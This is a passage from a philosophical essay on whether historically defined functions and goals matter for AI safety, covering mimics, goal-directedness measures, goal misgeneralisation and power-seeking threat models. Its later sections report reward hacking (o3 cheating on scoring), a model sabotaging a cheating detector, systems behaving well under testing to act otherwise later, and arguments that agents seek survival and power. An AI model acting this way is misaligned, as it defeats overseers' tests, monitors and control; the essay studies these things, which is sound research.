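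Butlin concludes that the mimic isn't an agent and so has no goals. He grants that in a sense it acts for the sake of later rewards, since those rewards explain why the original acts as it does, and therefore why the list has the entries it does. But only the original learned from the results of its actions. He also thinks Swampman would not immediately be an agent.

A real mimic is rarely exact. It matches the original only where its examples were a good enough guide, and if the original is still learning, the two will start to behave differently as soon as the rewards change. But Butlin's reason for denying that the mimic has goals would apply equally to one that matched a non-learning agent in every possible state.

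A similar question arises when a company releases a model and loads the same file of weights onto many machines. Butlin says that his claims are about particular implementations, and that an action must come from learning that the system has undergone. Read strictly, this would mean that no copy is an agent, because each started with finished weights. He presumably doesn't want this result, and could say that copying the file preserves the mechanism that learning shaped, whereas a mimic may produce the same outputs by a different mechanism. That distinction seems reasonable, though it makes the mechanism matter more than which system did the learning.

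Distillation, the method that DeepSeek used to make small models imitate R1, is a case of mimicry. A stranger case is merging, in which developers average the weights of two models that they trained separately from the same starting point. If a weight is 0.3 in one model and 0.5 in the other, it becomes 0.4 in the merged model, a value that no training process tested. On Millikan's theory, the merged model can still have derived functions, which come from the intentions of the people who merged it. It is much less clear whether Butlin should say that it has goals.

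The closest equivalent to Swampman would be a randomly generated file that happened to match a trained model's file. For a file of only a billion bits, the chance of a match is 1 in 2^1,000,000,000.

| System | What it does | Functions, for Millikan | Goals, for Butlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen agent | – | yes | yes |
| Copy of its file | the same | yes | presumably |
| Exact supervised mimic | the same | yes | no |
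| Merger with another model | perhaps something new | derived ones | unclear |
| File that matches by chance | the same | no | no |

### The argument from equal behaviour

These cases suggest an argument that goals of this historical kind don't matter to safety:

1. The harm that a system causes from now on depends on what it would do in the situations it meets.
2. Two systems can be alike in everything they would do, although only one has a history that gives it goals.
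3. Two such systems would cause the same harm in the same situations.
4. So having goals of this historical kind is not what makes a system dangerous.

Millikan and Butlin both accept the second premise, since it follows from their definitions. The argument compares the two systems in the same situation, so people's reactions to a system's history are not exceptions to the first premise. For example, a company might guard a model less carefully if it believed that the model was only a mimic, but that would put the two systems in different situations.

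In Davidson's example, a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. A lamp can do the same damage to the skin, and that burn hurts just as much even though it isn't sunburn. Similarly, the argument shows only that an AI system's origin adds nothing to the danger once the system exists. Training still matters to anyone who wants to avoid making a dangerous system, just as the sun matters to anyone who wants to avoid getting burned.

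It also leaves open whether the mimic has a goal in some other sense. But it rules out a new version of the sceptics' case, which holds that a model trained purely by imitation can't threaten anyone because it has no goals of its own. *Math for AI safety* (2026) mentions an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents set about hacking the site Hugging Face after another AI agent, not a human, gave them that goal. Anyone defending the site needed to know what the agents would try next, and learning that they were imitations of other agents would not have helped.

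### History as evidence

A defender of etiological theories can reply that we know only what a system has done so far and have to guess what else it would do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive mathematical limits on such guesses for agents whose behaviour is guided by an internal model of the world. Suppose a delivery robot always takes the bridge and never the tunnel. It may prefer the bridge, or it may have a model of the city in which the tunnel is closed. Its record is the same in both cases, but the two explanations lead to different predictions about what it will do once it learns that the tunnel is open.

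If the tunnel was closed throughout the robot's training, the second explanation becomes more plausible. History can also suggest where a mimic will fail. A program that learned to drive by imitating a careful driver may have seen few examples of returning to the road from the verge, so a tester who knows this would try the verge first.

This is a strong reason to keep records of how developers trained a system, but it doesn't refute the argument. If a file that formed by chance matched a trained model's file, the records of the trained model would predict the behaviour of both equally well. A system's history is useful because it is evidence of the system's present dispositions, which are still what make it dangerous.

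### Functions defined by the present

Another response is to keep functions but stop defining them by the past. In *Functions*, John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter (1987) propose that something has a biological function just when it gives a creature a propensity that improves the creature's chances of survival in its natural habitat. A propensity is a tendency, and it can exist even if it is never triggered. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, and a bee's sting likewise has a function even if the bee never uses it.

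They ask us to imagine a world exactly like ours that came into existence by chance five minutes ago. They find it hard to accept that nothing in that world has a function, as an etiological theory implies. On their own theory, the hearts in that world are for pumping, and so is Swampman's. They also think functions explain more on their theory. If having a function just means having persisted because of some effect, it is circular to say that a trait persisted because of its function.

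Bigelow and Pargetter's theory has problems, some of which they admit. It seems to imply that heart sounds have the function of alerting doctors, who use them in diagnosis. Bigelow and Pargetter suggest excluding effects that would exist even if they didn't help. Malfunction is a greater problem, because a heart that can't pump gives its owner no propensity to survive and so seems to lose its function, as it does on Cummins's theory. They say that an organ's natural habitat is a healthy body, which lets a healthy heart keep its function when the lungs have failed but doesn't help when the heart itself fails. The idea of a natural habitat also makes function depend partly on the past, since they say that when an environment suddenly changes, we at first go on treating the old one as natural.

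For artefacts, they suggest a propensity for selection in place of survival. A mechanism that makes a chatbot flatter its users could then have a function as soon as it appears, if it makes the developers likely to keep that version. But suppose an agent has a mechanism that would wipe a customer's backups in rare conditions, and the developers would remove it if they found it. This mechanism is dangerous, but it has no function on this theory because it doesn't make the developers any more likely to keep the agent. So even functions that depend only on the present are a poor guide to danger, because they pick out what helps a system to last.

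In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski calls a thing "historically-optimized" if some process in its past optimised it, and "structurally-optimized" if we can predict its features well by supposing that it was optimised. Swampman, an exact copy with no history, is only structurally optimised. In Demski's version of teleosemantics, a symbol means whatever it has been optimised to reflect, so whether Swampman's thoughts mean anything depends on which notion of optimisation we use.

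Each choice has a drawback. Somewhere in the universe, drifting gas has probably formed the shape "1+1=2" for an instant. If structure is enough for meaning, that shape means something. If history is necessary, the shape is meaningless, but so are Swampman's first thoughts. A reader, James Diacoumis, suggested to Demski that structure alone can separate the two cases, because Swampman has one mechanism that produces internal states and others that use them, while the gas has neither. This seems right, though it gives up the idea that a state gets its meaning from a history of selection.

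Demski finds both options acceptable. If he had to choose history, he wouldn't worry much about Swampman, because such a miracle doesn't seem important for AI safety. He cites the philosopher David Papineau, who argues, much as Millikan does, that a theory of this kind only has to fit the actual world. That is a fair answer about Swampman, but it doesn't cover the mimic, which needs no miracle and which developers approximate all the time.

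Ramana Kumar, an AI researcher, gives history less weight. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, he discusses "swamp hearts", which pump but have no evolutionary past. He thinks anyone who denies that they have a function has missed the point of caring about functions. In his view, evolution explains how something as unlikely as a heart came to exist. He calls this fascinating but a distraction from the question that matters more for alignment, which is what about the thing itself gives it a function.

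John proposes an answer in terms of compression. For some objects, the description that takes the fewest bits has the form "whatever does best at this objective, within these limits". John suggests that such an object is well modelled as having been optimised for that objective. John applies this idea to Steve's example of a pile of driftwood whose pieces fit together perfectly into a ball. The description works equally well whether someone spent decades collecting the pieces or a storm happened to wash them up together. It saves fewer bits as the pieces drift apart, so on this view purpose comes in degrees.

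Kumar worries that the proposal is too general, but he seems to be right about danger. A safety team examining a finished model needs to know how the model works, and its history matters to them only as a clue to that.

Nicholas Shea takes a middle position. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, he accepts that a newly formed Swampman has no settled representational content. But Shea thinks functions can also come from learning and from an organism's own survival, so Swampman can acquire them without evolution. His heart starts keeping him alive at once, and he soon begins to learn. An AI system that formed by chance could acquire functions in the same way if it went on learning, but not if its weights stayed fixed.

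This makes Swampman less of a problem for etiological theories, and it also illustrates the argument from equal behaviour. Suppose Swampman forms with a brain that will lead him to poison a reservoir. On Shea's view, he gradually comes to have states about the reservoir, but the people who drink from it are in as much danger in his first minute as a month later.

### Measuring goals without the history

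Many AI researchers already define agents by what they do or would do. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from Dennett's idea that we are entitled to treat something as having goals when this is a good way to predict it. They compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A "device" follows a rule that links what it senses to what it does. An "agent" pursues a goal. If both are equally likely at the start, the probability that the system is an agent is

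P(agent | behaviour) = *M*g / (*M*g + *M*d)

Here *M*g is the probability of the observed actions if the system is pursuing some goal, averaged over all the goals considered. *M*d is the probability of those actions if the system is following some rule, averaged over all the rules.

The researchers tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. Each possible rule chose a move based on the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. Both kinds of explanation allowed for random errors. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

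| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, with probability 0.92 |

For the straight path, the difference is 6.85. This makes the observed moves e^6.85, or about 940, times as probable if the triangle is an agent, which gives a probability of about 99.9% that it is one. The random path shows a weakness of the method, because the formula can only compare the two explanations with each other, even when neither is any good.

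Since the formula takes only behaviour into account, a perfect mimic gets the same score as the agent it copies, and so does anything that behaves in the right way by luck. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as anything could, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The paper therefore defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

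In their example, a mouse is in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.3. If the experimenter then swaps the probabilities for the cheese's location and gives the mouse enough trials to find out, a mouse that is after the cheese will start trying to go left.

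Swampman passes this test because he would change his plans if somebody told him the bridge was out. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* uses the same definition under the name "functional agency".

Kenton and colleagues say that a frozen game-playing network generally isn't an agent under this definition, because it won't adapt if someone reverses its controls. It would have learned to play differently if its developers had trained it with the controls reversed, so they count the network *together with its training process* as an agent. They treat a thermostat and its designers the same way. In their view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them, so the definition depends on history after all, though it seemed not to. Butlin, by contrast, counts the frozen network as an agent on its own. A language-model agent may meet Kenton and colleagues' definition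 even with frozen weights, because a user can tell it that the controls are reversed.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how goal-directed a system is, by calculating how much better we can predict its actions if we suppose it pursues a certain goal than if we guess at random. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is no more accidental. In a larger grid, the score fell as the system's moves became more random. The score for the original goal also fell as that goal became easier to reach, because success was then weaker evidence that the system was aiming at it.

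MacDermott and colleagues warn that their measure describes behaviour only under the conditions in which it was observed. Two almost identical systems can get very different scores if their first moves differ and take them to different parts of the grid. The score also depends on the choice of what to measure, because almost any system looks perfectly goal-directed if its supposed goal is to produce exactly the outputs it produces.

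A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by measuring how fully models use their abilities on tasks that require combining several. Most of the models tested in early 2025 were not fully goal-directed in this sense.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, add a more worrying problem. A system with a harmful goal could behave well during a test because this helps it later. Testers would then see it behave just like a harmless system, even though it would act differently in other situations. The argument from equal behaviour is about systems that would behave alike in every situation, which no finite set of tests can establish.

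Researchers studied both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, as it found its way through grids. They trained probes to read the internal activity and recovered a rough map of where the model was and where its goal lay. Most of the model's moves made sense given that map. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts.

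The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up 17% of the time, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. This may be because the model was presumably trained on many texts in which keys are worth having. But a model with the same weights and no history would move towards the key and pick it up just as often.

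## Which goal does a system have when several fit its history?

In most stories, a key comes with something to unlock. A language model trained on those stories might pick up keys in order to open doors, or simply because they are keys. Both habits fit the stories. Philosophers first encountered this difficulty when thinking about meaning. They call it the indeterminacy problem, one of the oldest objections to teleosemantics.

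### When two things always come together

Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, raised the problem in 1990 with the example of a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument. Suppose that in the frog's surroundings, all flies and only flies are small, dark, moving things. A frog that tracked flies would then eat exactly as well as one that tracked small, dark, moving things, so natural selection couldn't favour one over the other. If the frog's internal state means whatever selection favoured it for tracking, selection doesn't determine whether it means "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing". Fodor concluded that the meaning would depend on how we choose to describe the frog, which is close to what Searle says about functions.

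The problem remains even when one of the two things sometimes occurs without the other. The encyclopedia gives the example of antelopes whose altered haemoglobin takes up more oxygen. This lets them live on higher ground with richer summer pasture, so they stay healthier and leave more young. Selection favoured the new haemoglobin for all of these effects, because each led to the next. A frog likewise tracks dark specks in order to catch flies, and catches flies in order to eat. Its history contains the whole chain, and a theory has to specify which link the state is about.

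### Bergman's realism

Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, argues that some of this indeterminacy is real and harmless, though most philosophers treat it as a defect that a better theory would remove. Millikan and Neander disagree about how to work out what the frog's state means and about which answer a good theory should give. Bergman thinks the best explanation of their disagreement is that there is no single right answer, because the state has several contents at once, each useful for a different purpose. "Small dark thing" describes what triggers the state, while "food" explains why snapping was worth the effort.

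Bergman compares this indeterminacy to vagueness. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but the word is still useful, and it is plainly wrong to apply it to a man with a full head of hair. The frog's state is similarly open between a few candidates, though no one thinks it is about distant helicopters. In a later paper, *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (2024), Bergman doubts that vagueness is the same phenomenon, but he still holds that a state can answer to several standards. When the frog snaps at a speck of mud, its state resembles past successes because a dark speck was there, but differs from them because there was no food, so error is a matter of degree.

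In reply to the worry that human beliefs might be indeterminate too, Bergman argues that a state's content becomes more definite as the system learns to use more kinds of evidence. He imagines a frog that swallows some air-gun pellets, dislikes them, and learns to ignore any speck that follows the pop of the gun. If its state meant only "small dark thing", learning would have made the frog worse at detecting such things. It seems more natural to say that the frog has become better at recognising food, though Bergman admits that the state's meaning might instead have changed during the learning. Either way, the example shows that separating two candidate meanings requires the animal to meet situations in which they differ, and those situations have to change what it does.

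### A rule that picks one answer

Others want a single answer. Neander gets one by ruling out anything the frog's eyes can't respond to. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, starts with the properties of the target that help explain an animal's past success, and picks the one that best explains why the others occur together. Artiga's example is the dragonfly, which has neurons that fire when a small target moves across its view and steer it towards the target. Suppose that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes. The prey is small, nutritious, free of poison and a mosquito, and all of these facts help to explain why past dragonflies did well by chasing it. Being a mosquito explains why the prey is both small and nutritious, but being small doesn't explain why it is nutritious. So by this rule the neurons represent mosquitoes.

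The rule works well when the properties are linked in nature, but it helps less when a person has paired them, as often happens in training environments. If a game designer always puts a coin next to a wall, the designer's decision explains the pairing, and neither the coin nor the wall explains the other. Artiga allows that two properties can explain the rest equally well, in which case both stay in the content.

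### From meanings to goals

The problem also arises for desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Papineau holds that the content of a desire is the effect it has the function of producing. A desire for food makes an animal move, then eat, then absorb nutrients, and eventually have more offspring, and selection favoured the desire because of all these effects. Papineau later proposed to count only the immediate effect. That rules out absorbing nutrients and having offspring as the content, but critics doubt that it leaves just one candidate.

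Wright's plankton had a similar chain, in which keeping the light constant also kept the oxygen constant, until an experimenter with a lamp separated the two. In AI training, the developers decide whether any of the conditions separate two possible goals in this way. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines training as *ambiguous* between two goals if, in all the conditions that occur in training, the same ways of behaving are best for both. The paper proves that such training may produce an agent that keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the goal the developers did not intend, which is called goal misgeneralisation. The proof shows only that this can happen, which researchers had already demonstrated in video games.

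### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game that generates a new layout for every level. The agent sees only the pixels on the screen. It starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the level and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably.

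The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the enemies on the way. They describe the behaviour as consistent across ten training runs. The reason is easy to see if we compare the rewards of two agents that play perfectly, one aiming for the coin and the other for the end:

| Position of the coin | Reward for "reach the coin" | Reward for "reach the end" |
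|---|---|---|
| At the end, as in training | 10 | 10 |
| Off the route to the end | 10 | 0 |
| On the route, by luck | 10 | 10 |

Training contained only the first row, so the rewards couldn't favour either aim.

When the researchers moved the coin in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. Ignoring the coin would have reduced its average reward only slightly. Suppose an agent that ignores the coin still runs into it in half of the levels where the coin was moved. It then loses 10 points in 1% of all levels, so its average reward is 9.9 instead of 10.

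An average score can hide rare failures. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests methods that concentrate training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In a CoinRun level with the coin off the route, the shortfall would be the full 10 points, however rare such levels were. In small maze games, these methods prevented goal misgeneralisation more often than training on randomly chosen levels, though they didn't always succeed. Agents that failed at the intended goal still did well at the unintended one, which had never earned them a reward.

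Langosco and colleagues also looked at what the CoinRun agent had learned. Its network has an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was higher near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference to it. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor kept running and passed through the wall all 114 times that it got there. So the actor behaved as if the aim were to go right, and the critic's estimates fitted the aim of reaching the wall. A single history of rewards had produced two different results in one system, and neither was the coin. (The agent did pick up the coin a little more often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so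 it wasn't completely indifferent to it.)

Another of their experiments is closer to Fodor's frog example. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, so training never separated the colour from the shape. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. A designer who wanted it to find yellow things would say that it had generalised correctly, while one who wanted it to find lines would say that it had not.

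### Following a misleading partner

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one game to the next. The agent received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and it could observe the rewards it had received. In training it often had a partner that knew the order and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner had gone.

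The researchers then paired the agent with a partner that took the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed anyway, collected repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It had never been rewarded for following as such, though its training did include a separate exercise in predicting where the partner was, which may have encouraged it to pay attention to the partner. The penalties clearly indicated a mistake, but following had presumably brought so few of them in training that the agent never learned to stop following when penalized.

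When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. This did little harm, because an agent that does nothing collects no penalties. Following the wrong partner was worse because the agent still navigated well.

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the training history fits the intended goal better than the alternative. Shah and colleagues also trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields protected it from the monsters but never earned a reward. Its training games lasted 25 steps and ended while monsters were still around. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields, so it collected fewer apples. The training rewards distinguished apples from shields, but an agent that always preferred shields would have done well enough in the short games. An agent trained in games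 of 100 steps didn't have this problem.

### How to describe the CoinRun agent

The CoinRun agent fails to perform its function because its surroundings have changed, like plankton that follow a lamp into stale water. Training preserved its way of playing because it led to coins, so getting coins is what that way of playing is for, and the agent no longer gets them. A function theorist might therefore say that the agent is malfunctioning. That description predicts that its reward will fall, but not where it will run, since a broken thing can fail in many ways. An engineer who accepted it would look for a fault in the network and find none, because the network is doing just what it did in training. An engineer who saw that the surroundings had changed could keep the coin at the end of every level, which would work as long as somebody controls the levels.

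Measurement can also distinguish this kind of failure from a breakdown. Langosco and colleagues applied the formula from *Agents and Devices*, which compares how well a goal and a fixed rule explain a path, to simulated paths in a small grid. The probability that a path came from an agent was 0.9999 when the path led reliably to the place where the goal used to be, but only 0.07 when the path became random after the starting point changed.

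That supports a second description, in which the agent is pursuing a different goal, such as going right. If this description is correct, the agent will run past the coin and through the wall, and making it better at jumping will only help it go right, not get the coin. An engineer who believes this will change the training so that going right is no longer enough, rather than work on the agent's skills. The result with 2% of the levels shows that this can work.

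But a theory based on history may not allow this description. Going right earned a reward only because it led to the coin, so by Wright's formula the agent went right for the sake of the coin at least as much as for the sake of the end. Neander's argument about the frog's eyes suggests a reply. If the agent's moves hardly depended on the coin, training must have favoured it for going right, which happened to lead to coins, and not for seeking them. This seems the best case a function theorist can make for the second description, though it extends Neander's argument beyond perception.

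Bergman's realism suggests a third description, that training left the agent with no single goal. Its functions were to reach the coin, to reach the end and to go right, and nothing in its history ranks them. An engineer can't use this description to predict what the agent will do when the coin moves, but it is a reason to list the goals that fit the training, build a test in which they conflict, and not rely on the agent until it has passed. That is good advice, especially for the agent that learned to find yellow lines.

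However, a system's dispositions can favour one goal even when its history fits several. During training, the CoinRun agent was already disposed to run past a misplaced coin, but no training level could reveal this. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, follows Dennett in attributing to a system whatever goals help us to predict, understand or control its behaviour. By this standard the agent's goal is to go right, whatever its history, although during training an observer would have predicted its behaviour equally well by supposing that it wanted the coin.

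So the third description is the most useful until someone moves the coin, and the second is the most useful after that. To predict the result of moving the coin, an engineer would also need to know which goals a network tends to learn when several earn the same reward. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favour goals that depend on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. Going right is simpler than finding a coin, but this expectation is only a rough guide, and a record of the rewards doesn't contain it.

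### Soares's objection to "misgeneralisation"

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks that the word "misgeneralisation" is misleading. It suggests that a system learned the right concept and then extended it wrongly to new cases. He distinguishes two ways in which an AI system that seemed to be making people happy could turn out badly:

- It could be pursuing a concept of happiness that matches ours in ordinary cases but also covers people in cells on a constant supply of opiates.
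- It could have a mixture of other goals that happened to make people happy in training, and whose balance changes when the system becomes more capable or its circumstances change.

Soares thinks the word fits both cases poorly, especially the mixture. He draws a comparison with human evolution, in which natural selection favoured our ancestors for passing on their genes, and people later invented condoms. A concept of genetic fitness had never guided what those people wanted, so they weren't misapplying one.

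He has a practical reason for insisting on this. A system can know what people mean by "happiness" and still pursue something else. In that case, developers have to get the system to care about one thing in particular, which is a different task from correcting a concept. Someone who thinks the system has misunderstood the word may also wrongly expect the problem to disappear as systems become more intelligent.

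The CoinRun results seem to support Soares, since the critic's estimates give little sign that the agent ever valued the coin. But researchers can use the word "misgeneralisation" without assuming that it did. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system when its behaviour amounts to doing some task well, and they say explicitly that the system needn't represent or desire the goal. On their definition, the match between the agent's behaviour and the designer's goal fails to generalise. A function theorist can also defend the "mis-", since training reinforced the agent's way of playing because it got coins, which it no longer does. Still, Soares is right that the word encourages people to imagine a misunderstanding.

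### What language models learn to pursue

The same ambiguity can arise within a single prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of sums with exactly two unknown values, in which the computer asked for each value and then gave the answer. The model responded correctly to sums with one or three unknowns. For 6 + 2, which has none, it produced the question "What's 6?" The examples fitted both "ask for whatever you don't know" and "ask something before you answer".

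It can also be hard to tell whether a model has learned the wrong goal or has learned what its training rewarded. InstructGPT once gave detailed advice on shoplifting, although its developers wanted it to be harmless. Shah and colleagues suggest that it was trained mostly on innocent questions, for which informative answers are also harmless. But the developers had also told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have rewarded answers like this one. An engineer would need to add more harmful questions to the training data to fix the first problem, and change the raters' instructions to fix the second.

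Reward hacking, or specification gaming, occurs when a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't want. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, scored badly by its own reward. Both problems can begin with two things that usually go together, as when a correct program passes its tests or a good answer looks good to the person judging it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that training on feedback may reward the appearance of correctness, and that even a small difference between the intended goal and the learned one can affect many later actions over a long task. One remedy is to score each step of the work as well as the result, but the review notes that the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics and doesn't show that it would catch an agent pursuing the wrong goal throughout a long task.

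METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, or about 30%. In one case, it found the correct answer the scoring program had already worked out and submitted it. On a larger set of software tasks, it cheated in only 0.7% of attempts, perhaps because it usually couldn't see how METR would score them. After one case of cheating, METR asked o3 ten times whether it had acted as the user intended, and it answered no every time. This fits Soares's point that knowing what people want is different from pursuing it.

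In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported an experiment in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. It then began to misbehave in ways that had never earned it a reward. When they asked it to work on a program for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the program in 12% of attempts. They then repeated the training, but told the model in the prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Both versions of the training rewarded the same kind of cheating, but in the second the model was cheating with permission instead of against its instructions, and that changed what else it learned to do.

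## Which accounts of AI danger depend on understanding?

Searle argued that a machine could threaten us by itself only if it was conscious. Whether he is right depends on how the harm would come about. AI researchers have described several different ways an AI system could cause serious harm, in step-by-step accounts called threat models. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that catastrophe doesn't require a machine to be conscious, hostile or intent on harm. They also warn that evidence for one step of a threat model isn't evidence for the others, so it makes sense to ask separately what each step requires of the machine.

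A step in an account of AI danger may require only that the system be disposed to behave a certain way in certain circumstances, for whatever reason. Or it may require semantic content, or even comprehension. Some steps require nothing of the system because they concern people or the world.

### A badly specified objective

Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a system that learned to play a boat-racing video game. Its designers rewarded it for scoring points, which seemed a reasonable stand-in for racing well. The system found that it could keep collecting points by steering the boat in circles, so it did that instead of winning. The same thing could happen with higher stakes:

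1. The objective omits something that people care about.
2. The system is good at achieving the objective.
3. Its success damages what the objective omits.
4. Nobody stops it in time.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a reason to expect step 1. Someone buying a product weighs its price, safety, looks and durability without being able to say how much each counts, and relies on other values without noticing. Nobody can write all of this down for a machine. Heylighen doubts most stories of AI catastrophe but accepts that a system that strongly optimizes one measure will tend to find loopholes in it.

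Step 2 requires only dispositions. The boat program didn't need to know what a race was, and Russell's delivery-route planner can be dangerous without having goals in Butlin's sense. The remaining steps depend on how the world works and how quickly people react.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a machine that has to maximise human happiness, measures it by counting smiling faces, and fills the universe with tiny smileys. The machine could do this without confusing smileys with happiness, because knowing what people mean by happiness is different from pursuing it, as Soares pointed out. This distinction answers the common objection that a really intelligent system would know better. According to Heylighen, critics raised that objection to Yudkowsky's example, saying that anything which confuses smileys with happiness is hardly intelligent.

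Content matters more for explaining accidents in which a system's goal is harmless but its information is wrong. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine imagines a drone whose goal is to deliver a pizza, but whose map labels a highway as the destination. The drone sets the pizza down in traffic, which endangers drivers whether or not anyone calls the map false. Calling it false attributes content to it, and helps an engineer see that the map needs correcting and the goal doesn't.

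### Power as a means to most goals

A more worrying threat model involves a system that tries to gain power. Bales and colleagues present the argument as answers to four questions.

- *Why would an AI system seek power?* Some subgoals help with a wide variety of final goals. They include staying in operation, acquiring resources and improving oneself. A system that wants to prove theorems, for example, could use money to hire research assistants or buy computing time. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
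- *Why would it succeed?* It might be much better than people at persuasion, weapons design or trading. There might also be a huge number of copies working together, or people might hand over power voluntarily, as when an army lets software control its drones.
- *Why would this be a catastrophe?* The system might compete with people for resources, or disempower them so that they can't interfere.
- *Why would anyone deploy such a system?* Companies and governments compete, some people don't take the danger seriously, and a system may appear safe until its developers release it.

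Bales and colleagues say that the argument doesn't assume consciousness or humanlike beliefs and desires. It does assume that AI systems will have goals of some kind. Eric Drexler, whom they cite, argued in 2019 that developers could and should build advanced AI without goals. Since then, companies have trained many models on long tasks, which is enough for the models to have goals on Butlin's account.

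Some philosophers have doubted the answer to the first question. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to make the question precise. He describes an agent's situation as a tree in which some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance, and each path ends in a final outcome. Each strategy the agent could choose produces a probability distribution over these outcomes. One position gives the agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of these distributions.

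Tarsney then considers an agent whose goals we know nothing about. It maximises expected utility, and we have no reason to think it values any particular outcome more than another, though it isn't indifferent between all of them. Suppose it can move to position A, where it can bring about outcome X or Y, or to position B, where it can bring about X, Y or Z. It loses nothing by choosing B. If we ignore ties, there is a 1/3 chance that Z is its favourite outcome, in which case it definitely chooses B. Otherwise A and B are equally good and it picks at random. So it chooses B with probability

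1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

Tarsney proves that when one position offers everything another does and something more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose the first position. If the wider range extends the narrower one in every direction, as extra money or computing power might allow, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival usually gives the first kind of advantage, because a surviving agent can act or do nothing, and doing nothing is the only option a destroyed agent has.

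An agent may even take risks for power. Suppose its expected utility is 0.5 if it stays where it is, 0.9 if it gains power and 0 if it tries and fails. If *p* is the probability of failure, it will try when (1 − *p*) × 0.9 is more than 0.5, so when *p* is below about 44%.

However, real choices usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney shows that we can't always say which option offers more power in a sense that would predict what the agent does. Take four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. The table gives the expected utility of each option for two agents:

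| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We can't predict an agent's choice without knowing which kind it is.

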